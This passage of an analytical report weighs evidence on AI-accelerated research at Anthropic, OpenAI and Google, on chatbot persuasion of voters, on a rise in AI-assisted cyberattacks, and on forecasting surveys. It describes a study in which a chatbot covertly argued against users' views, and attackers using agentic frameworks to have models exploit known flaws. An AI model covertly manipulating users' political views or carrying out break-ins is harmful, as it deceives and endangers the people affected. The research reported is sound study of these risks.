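The result hardly changes with σ, the elasticity of substitution, because a researcher who could easily replace other work with code would need a smaller speed-up to produce eight times as much code. The last row of the table shows the result of his formula when substitution is easy.

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
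|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The first row is impossible because at σ = 0 every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instantaneous coding would free only half of a researcher's time, which could at most double the research and the code it needs. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code, so either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code contributes little to research.

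Some evidence supports the second explanation. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that is nearly worthless, useful code has risen by a factor of only 2.7 and a researcher's output by a factor of 1.6. Kwa considers about 2.5 times a reasonable estimate, but notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

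Research also needs computing power to train and test models. Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers who produce 2.5 times as much would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. To double their pace, they would have to produce 3.5 times as much. Researchers can therefore write eight times as much code and still progress less than twice as fast, even if nothing goes wrong.

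Anthropic's other evidence suggests that AI has become very good at running experiments but is weaker at choosing them. In a standard test, the company asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it doesn't carry over to real training.

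To test judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether they are taking a wrong turn, so they would still have to judge the advice themselves.

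### Outside measurements of Anthropic's progress

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have risen during 2026. In April, it described the speedup as well short of a doubling. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

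METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They published the results in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

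| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI, and AI increased that rate by about two-thirds. With the same 80% share, the 1.4 figure would imply an increase of about 30%. The two-thirds estimate is close to the result of Kwa's formula, but both are too uncertain for their agreement to be much evidence.

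METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. Human or organisational changes probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to avoid helping its competitors. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and needs the company's cooperation for future work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

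The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

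### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers work than about how fast its models improve. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents were then doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

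Agent hours measure how long agents run, so an agent that accomplishes little would still raise the total. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, but OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

A more direct measure is how often agents complete a task without help. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates this for the tasks that researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results:

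| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages don't show how much results varied by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The agents have also become expensive, with the heaviest users spending up to $23,000 a day on them at list prices (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

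These rates probably understate how much the agents improved, since researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust them. But they don't include the time researchers spend checking results or cleaning up failures. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, so people were still setting the direction.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its new model, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

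Google also tracks its models with a capability index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Strictly, the term means AI designing its own successors, but he seems to have meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug new models. He also linked it to a faster launch schedule, and Google did release four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The two statements can both be true, because a company can release models more often without progressing faster. But their emphasis is very different, and Google hasn't published figures that would explain the change.

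### What the measures can detect

The companies' records seem to conflict partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | How far AI has taken over typing | Whether people get more done |
| Lines or changes per engineer | A rise in the volume of code | Whether the code is useful |
| Staff surveys | Gains across a whole job | Errors in people's own estimates |
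| Agents' success rate | Work that AI can finish alone | Time spent on checking, and tasks that nobody hands over |
| Capability index | A lasting change in the pace of progress | Its cause, and small or recent changes |

Only the capability index directly measures the predicted consequence, and it is getting less reliable. Models now solve most of the problems on many benchmarks, so the result depends heavily on the few hard problems that remain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

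Staff surveys, by contrast, are easy to run but hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

All three companies sell AI models and benefit if customers and investors believe their tools greatly increase productivity. Redwood Research noted that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing fast. Companies have reasons to be more modest in safety reports, since rapid acceleration could require stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic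 risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The mixed incentives may also explain some of the difference between Google's report and its chief's interview, but neither the incentives nor the difference shows that anyone gave false figures.

### Has AI research sped up?

Google's steady index could mean that AI coding hasn't sped up research at all, but that is harder to defend for Anthropic. In spring 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single model and its abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later examined the internal data and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. An acceleration of only 1.1 times is still possible under some of METR's analyses,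 but it is at the very bottom of the range.

The acceleration at Google may instead be too recent to see. At OpenAI, agents' total running time passed people's total working time only in June 2026, and most of Google's shift to heavy AI involvement happened between April and September. A model released in October depends largely on research done before that shift.

Even a perfect index would take time to show a modest change in the pace of progress. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, and individual models land up to 2 points above or below the trend. If progress doubled in April, a model released in October would be clearly above the old trend, by 6 points. If progress rose by only 20%, the model would be 1.2 points above it, which is within the normal variation. Google's index is therefore fairly good evidence against a large acceleration that began early in the year, but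 weak evidence against a small or recent one.

It is also possible that AI is speeding researchers up while each further gain takes more work, because the easier improvements have already been made. If the work needed for a given gain doubles in a year and AI doubles what researchers can do, the index rises at the same rate as before, although without AI that rate would have halved. Testing this would take several years of data on research effort and results, which none of the three companies has published.

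A shortage of computing power would have a similar effect, and there is some direct evidence of one. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the next week the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power (OpenAI). Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power was limiting them more than the time it takes to write code. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the shortage may matter more at some companies than at others.

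The evidence fits a moderate acceleration at Anthropic better than no acceleration. Nobody outside Google can yet tell whether AI's contribution there is small, too recent to show, or offset by something else. The next few models should help distinguish these explanations. If the effect is too recent to show, Google's index should rise above its old trend during 2027 by more than extra computing power can explain. If computing power is the limit, the index should keep following the company's investment in chips, however much of the code AI writes.

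Full automation would be a much larger step than any of these records describe. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early evidence from a new test, InnovationEval, suggests AI cannot yet automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not said how much faster it expects its models to improve once it has one.

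## Predicted harms: persuasion and cyberattacks

Forecasts of harm also depend on linking assumptions. A chatbot that can change people's minds will swing an election only if enough voters talk to it about politics. A model that can find flaws in software will increase cyberattacks only if criminals exploit the flaws before anyone fixes them. So far AI has had little visible effect on elections. Cyberattacks also changed little for a long time, but then rose within weeks.

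### The 2024 elections

Long before ChatGPT, election experts worried about *deepfakes*, which are realistic AI-generated images, video or audio. In 2018 several AI researchers bet cocktails on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone exposed it. No such video had appeared by the end of that year, when the bet expired.

Most later warnings had no such measure. In May 2023, Business Insider ran a headline saying that the next election "can't handle a world powered by ChatGPT". The following January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. It pointed out that convincing fakes had become easy to produce and that nearly three billion people were due to vote.

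The forecast technology was in use by January 2024, when thousands of voters received a phone call just before New Hampshire's primary in which a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. But researchers who counted election deepfakes found few. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, identified 16 that went viral during the British general election of 2024 and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that WIRED had collected from around the world. They judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones fairly cheaply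 without AI.

These counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised, and one well-timed fake could matter more than many others. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording seemed to catch a party leader planning to rig the vote. His party lost by about five percentage points, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result. As far as anyone can tell, the predicted effect did not occur in 2024. Misleading clips and plain lies were already plentiful, so the cost of making them was not the limiting factor.

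### A persuasive chatbot needs an audience

AI has since become much better at changing minds in conversation. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposing voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

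| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of ordinary people | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, just over three times the 7 pence increase from professional canvassers. The June version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three.

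The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its effect also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

The participants had all agreed to a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments like Hackenburg's guarantee that people receive the message, but a forecast about elections assumes that they will also receive it in everyday life.

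Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that assumption in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

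Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so by this measure it could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small shift.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers paid participants to chat at least ten times a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise the subject.

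But rarity explains only part of the result. On the three-question scale, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If meeting it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. People who encountered the argument were usually trying to do something else, and the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and the weaker effect of a passing mention reduced it about fivefold further. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

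The experiment provides much less evidence about competing messages. Few American politicians talk about basic income, so participants probably heard little from the other side. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect in an election, where voters hear from both sides.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users noticed even the mild persuasion, rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers accept that a small effect could still matter in a close election, and people may come to discuss politics with chatbots more often. In late September 2026, weeks before the American midterms, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

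### Cyberattacks: two quiet years, then a rise

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable, previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting *known* flaws, which would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

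Cyberattacks did not rise at first. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about thirty organisations, but the group broke into only a few of them. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, put the rate of nationally significant incidents in spring 2026 at four a week, about the same as the previous October. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (22 September 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

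Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that as of 3 November experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws coming to light. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks had apparently been increasing for about two months before officials were confident enough to announce the rise. Anyone who judged the forecast in October would have concluded that the predicted effect had not yet appeared, although it was arriving on time.

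The rise also came about less dramatically than many people had feared. Attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in step by step. Security teams had originally used such programs to test their own defences. The attackers combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. The model found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes.

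Attackers already knew of far more weaknesses than they had time to exploit, so they had little need for the ability to find unknown flaws, which had attracted most of the attention. The frameworks helped them by reducing the labour needed to exploit the weaknesses they knew about.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cites a maxim that all offensive problems are technical ones. This helps explain why the effect spread so quickly once it began. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval or retrained staff, while defenders have to install fixes without breaking anything. American policymakers are now looking at a series of outages that the rush to install fixes seems to have partly caused.

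AI's hacking ability is still growing. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test contained no planted flaw. Any effect of those models on attacks would be in addition to the current rise.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The NCSC can often tell that attackers used AI because the current frameworks are "noisy" and easy to detect, but it has not published a count. Japan has published counts that cover every kind of unauthorised access, with or without AI. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of incidents that businesses reported to the country's privacy regulator:

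| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

A fivefold jump in one month is hard to dismiss, and *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, links many of the attacks to AI tools. But the figures count reports, which may reach the regulator well after the break-in. Companies may also have checked their systems more carefully once breaches were in the news. A single break-in at a supplier may lead every client whose data it held to file a report, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a surge in such breaches. The figures could also understate the total, because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

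News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the language barrier protected Japanese companies from foreign hackers until AI removed it. Its removal may have contributed to the jump in October 2026, but it does not explain the timing, because chatbots could write fluent Japanese by 2023. The frameworks fit the timing better.

Estimates from the security industry are lower. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, cites a Reuters survey in which 16 security firms reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier and blamed AI. These firms sell protection against attacks, so they benefit if the threat seems large. But some were turning customers away, which a firm is unlikely to do just to exaggerate demand.

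There is good evidence that attackers now use AI widely and that break-ins have increased, but it is unknown how much of the increase would have happened without AI. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many attacks AI caused, because some hackers would have attacked the same targets without it.

### HAWK: a consequence that needed only a decision

HAWK was a digital signature method designed to prevent forgery even by quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

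Cryptographers measure key strength in bits. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits cuts that to about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which was possible because nobody was using it yet and no software had to be replaced. SHA-1, a widely used method for giving files a short digital fingerprint, is taking much longer to retire. Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005 and carried out a practical one in 2017, but the US government has given its agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it. An attack on a scheme as common as SHA-1 could therefore leave systems exposed for years, even if AI found the attack as quickly as it found the one on HAWK.

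### Did warnings prevent some of the harm?

A forecast of harm can cause its own failure if people act on it. Let *h* be the chance of the harm if nobody does anything, and *e* the share of that risk that defences remove. The chance that the harm occurs is then

h × (1 − e)

A year without the predicted harm doesn't show whether defences worked or the danger was always small. If the chance of harm was 80% and defences removed nine-tenths of it, the remaining chance is 8%, the same as if it had always been 8% and the defences did nothing.

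The millennium bug is the classic example. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on fixing computers that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But both countries also benefited from software that manufacturers elsewhere had already fixed, so the comparison can't show how much of the spending was unnecessary.

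Records of failed attempts can help separate the two explanations. Many failed attempts would suggest that defences stopped a serious threat, while few would suggest that the threat was minor. Before the 2024 elections, 20 technology companies agreed to combat deceptive AI content, and OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the vote. These refusals may have prevented little harm, since many of the requests were probably jokes and a determined propagandist could have used an image generator with fewer restrictions. Few deceptive fakes appeared even though such tools were freely available, so lack of demand probably mattered more than the refusals.

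Defenders have a stronger claim to have prevented some cyberattacks. In May 2026, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to prepare for a surge in security fixes. By autumn, large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government also used AI to search its own networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. Attackers can't use a flaw against an organisation that has installed the fix, but nobody knows how many of these flaws criminals would have found.

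Judging by the attacks that succeeded, the warnings worked only where people followed them. According to the NCSC, good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen since September. Researchers could test this by comparing break-ins at organisations that installed fixes within days with those at similar organisations that took months. The faster organisations probably protect themselves in other ways too, so the comparison would tend to exaggerate the benefit of the fixes.

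## Surveys and forecast scorecards: how forecasters have treated the gap

Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people, so they are a better guide than individual forecasts such as Hinton's to how much time forecasters in general expect between an ability and its effects. The best-known survey result seems to show a gap of about 70 years, but much of that may come from how the questions were worded.

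### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for every *occupation*.

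| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because the instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a gap in the 2016 survey. Researchers in that survey put machines able to do every task about 45 years away and full automation of labour 122 years away.

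Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- They asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.
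- Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and forecast when employers would actually use the machines.

The last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) describes full automation in this survey as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If many respondents read the question that way, the 69 years are partly a forecast of slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into ordinary use). We can't tell from the survey how many did, so it is poor evidence of how long AI researchers expect diffusion to take.

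Small changes in the wording of a single question also had large effects. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance that it would be reached within a set number of years. For machines able to do every task, the median was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an even larger difference in a 2023 study of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events.

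AI Impacts repeated its researcher survey in 2024. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the results as "sooner than we thought". But at least one date moved later. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2050. In the 2024 survey the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI reached that milestone in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

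### Large effects without human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In spring 2026 it asked about AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

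The 2050 figure therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The same experts expected large effects much sooner. They gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as electricity, including a 35% chance that it would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. But their answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI would outperform most professionals by 2039. They evidently think that less capable AI could still transform society, and do so faster than electricity did, which American factories took about 40 years to adopt.

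InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports on a March 2026 study in which Karger and colleagues asked economists for *conditional forecasts*, which estimate one thing on the assumption that another happens. About 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% if AI progressed slowly and 55.0% if it progressed rapidly. A very large difference in AI's abilities changed the median forecast by only about 4 percentage points. The economists were far from certain, and their forecasts under rapid progress ranged from 45.5% to 61.0%. This method isolates the assumption that links AI's progress to its consequences, because the economists did not have to agree on how fast AI would improve.

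### Grading *AI 2027*

Some forecasters have begun to grade their own predictions. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes a future in which AI takes over programming in 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. Their results include both abilities and effects:

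| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | Ability | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do | Ability | 1.04 times the predicted pace on the intended curve, 0.66 times on the published one, which contained an error |
| OpenAI earning at a rate of $18 billion a year | Effect | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion AI company by June 2025 | Effect | OpenAI reached it in October |
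| Faster AI research | Effect | Behind |

The effects were not consistently further behind the forecast than the abilities were. The poor result for AI research is also partly a measurement problem. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, said it had set the starting value too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally would have raised the original 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, so their choice of the less flattering method counts in their favour.

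But the grade covers only the lead-up to the main prediction. The claim that automated programming would lead to superintelligence within about a year was not due for testing until 2027.

### How the forecast moved back to 2027

These forecast dates moved later during 2025, as did many others. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity that focuses on AI risk, reports that the median forecast for general AI on the website Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. One reason was that models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become equally good at everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

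The trend then reversed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks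 before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From it, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then made several new projections:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
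|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely on about a year of data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 for Anthropic's total acceleration. The group also could not establish why its old model had failed, yet the earliest date in the table still depends on that model.

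The update improves on earlier forecasts in one respect. In April the group relied mainly on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and had to assume how that ability would affect research. By November it was using an estimate of the effect on research.

### Were abilities forecast too late and effects too early?

80,000 Hours quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but useful only at the rate sceptics predicted. If he was right, and if forecasters also tend to underestimate technical progress, we should expect forecasts to put capabilities too late and their effects too early.

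The most useful test is a survey of 421 people who forecast at the start of 2025 where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | None to speak of |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | None to speak of |
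| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Of the three clearly wrong forecasts about abilities, two predicted slower progress than occurred and one predicted faster, a split that could easily be due to chance. The two forecasts about effects erred in opposite directions.

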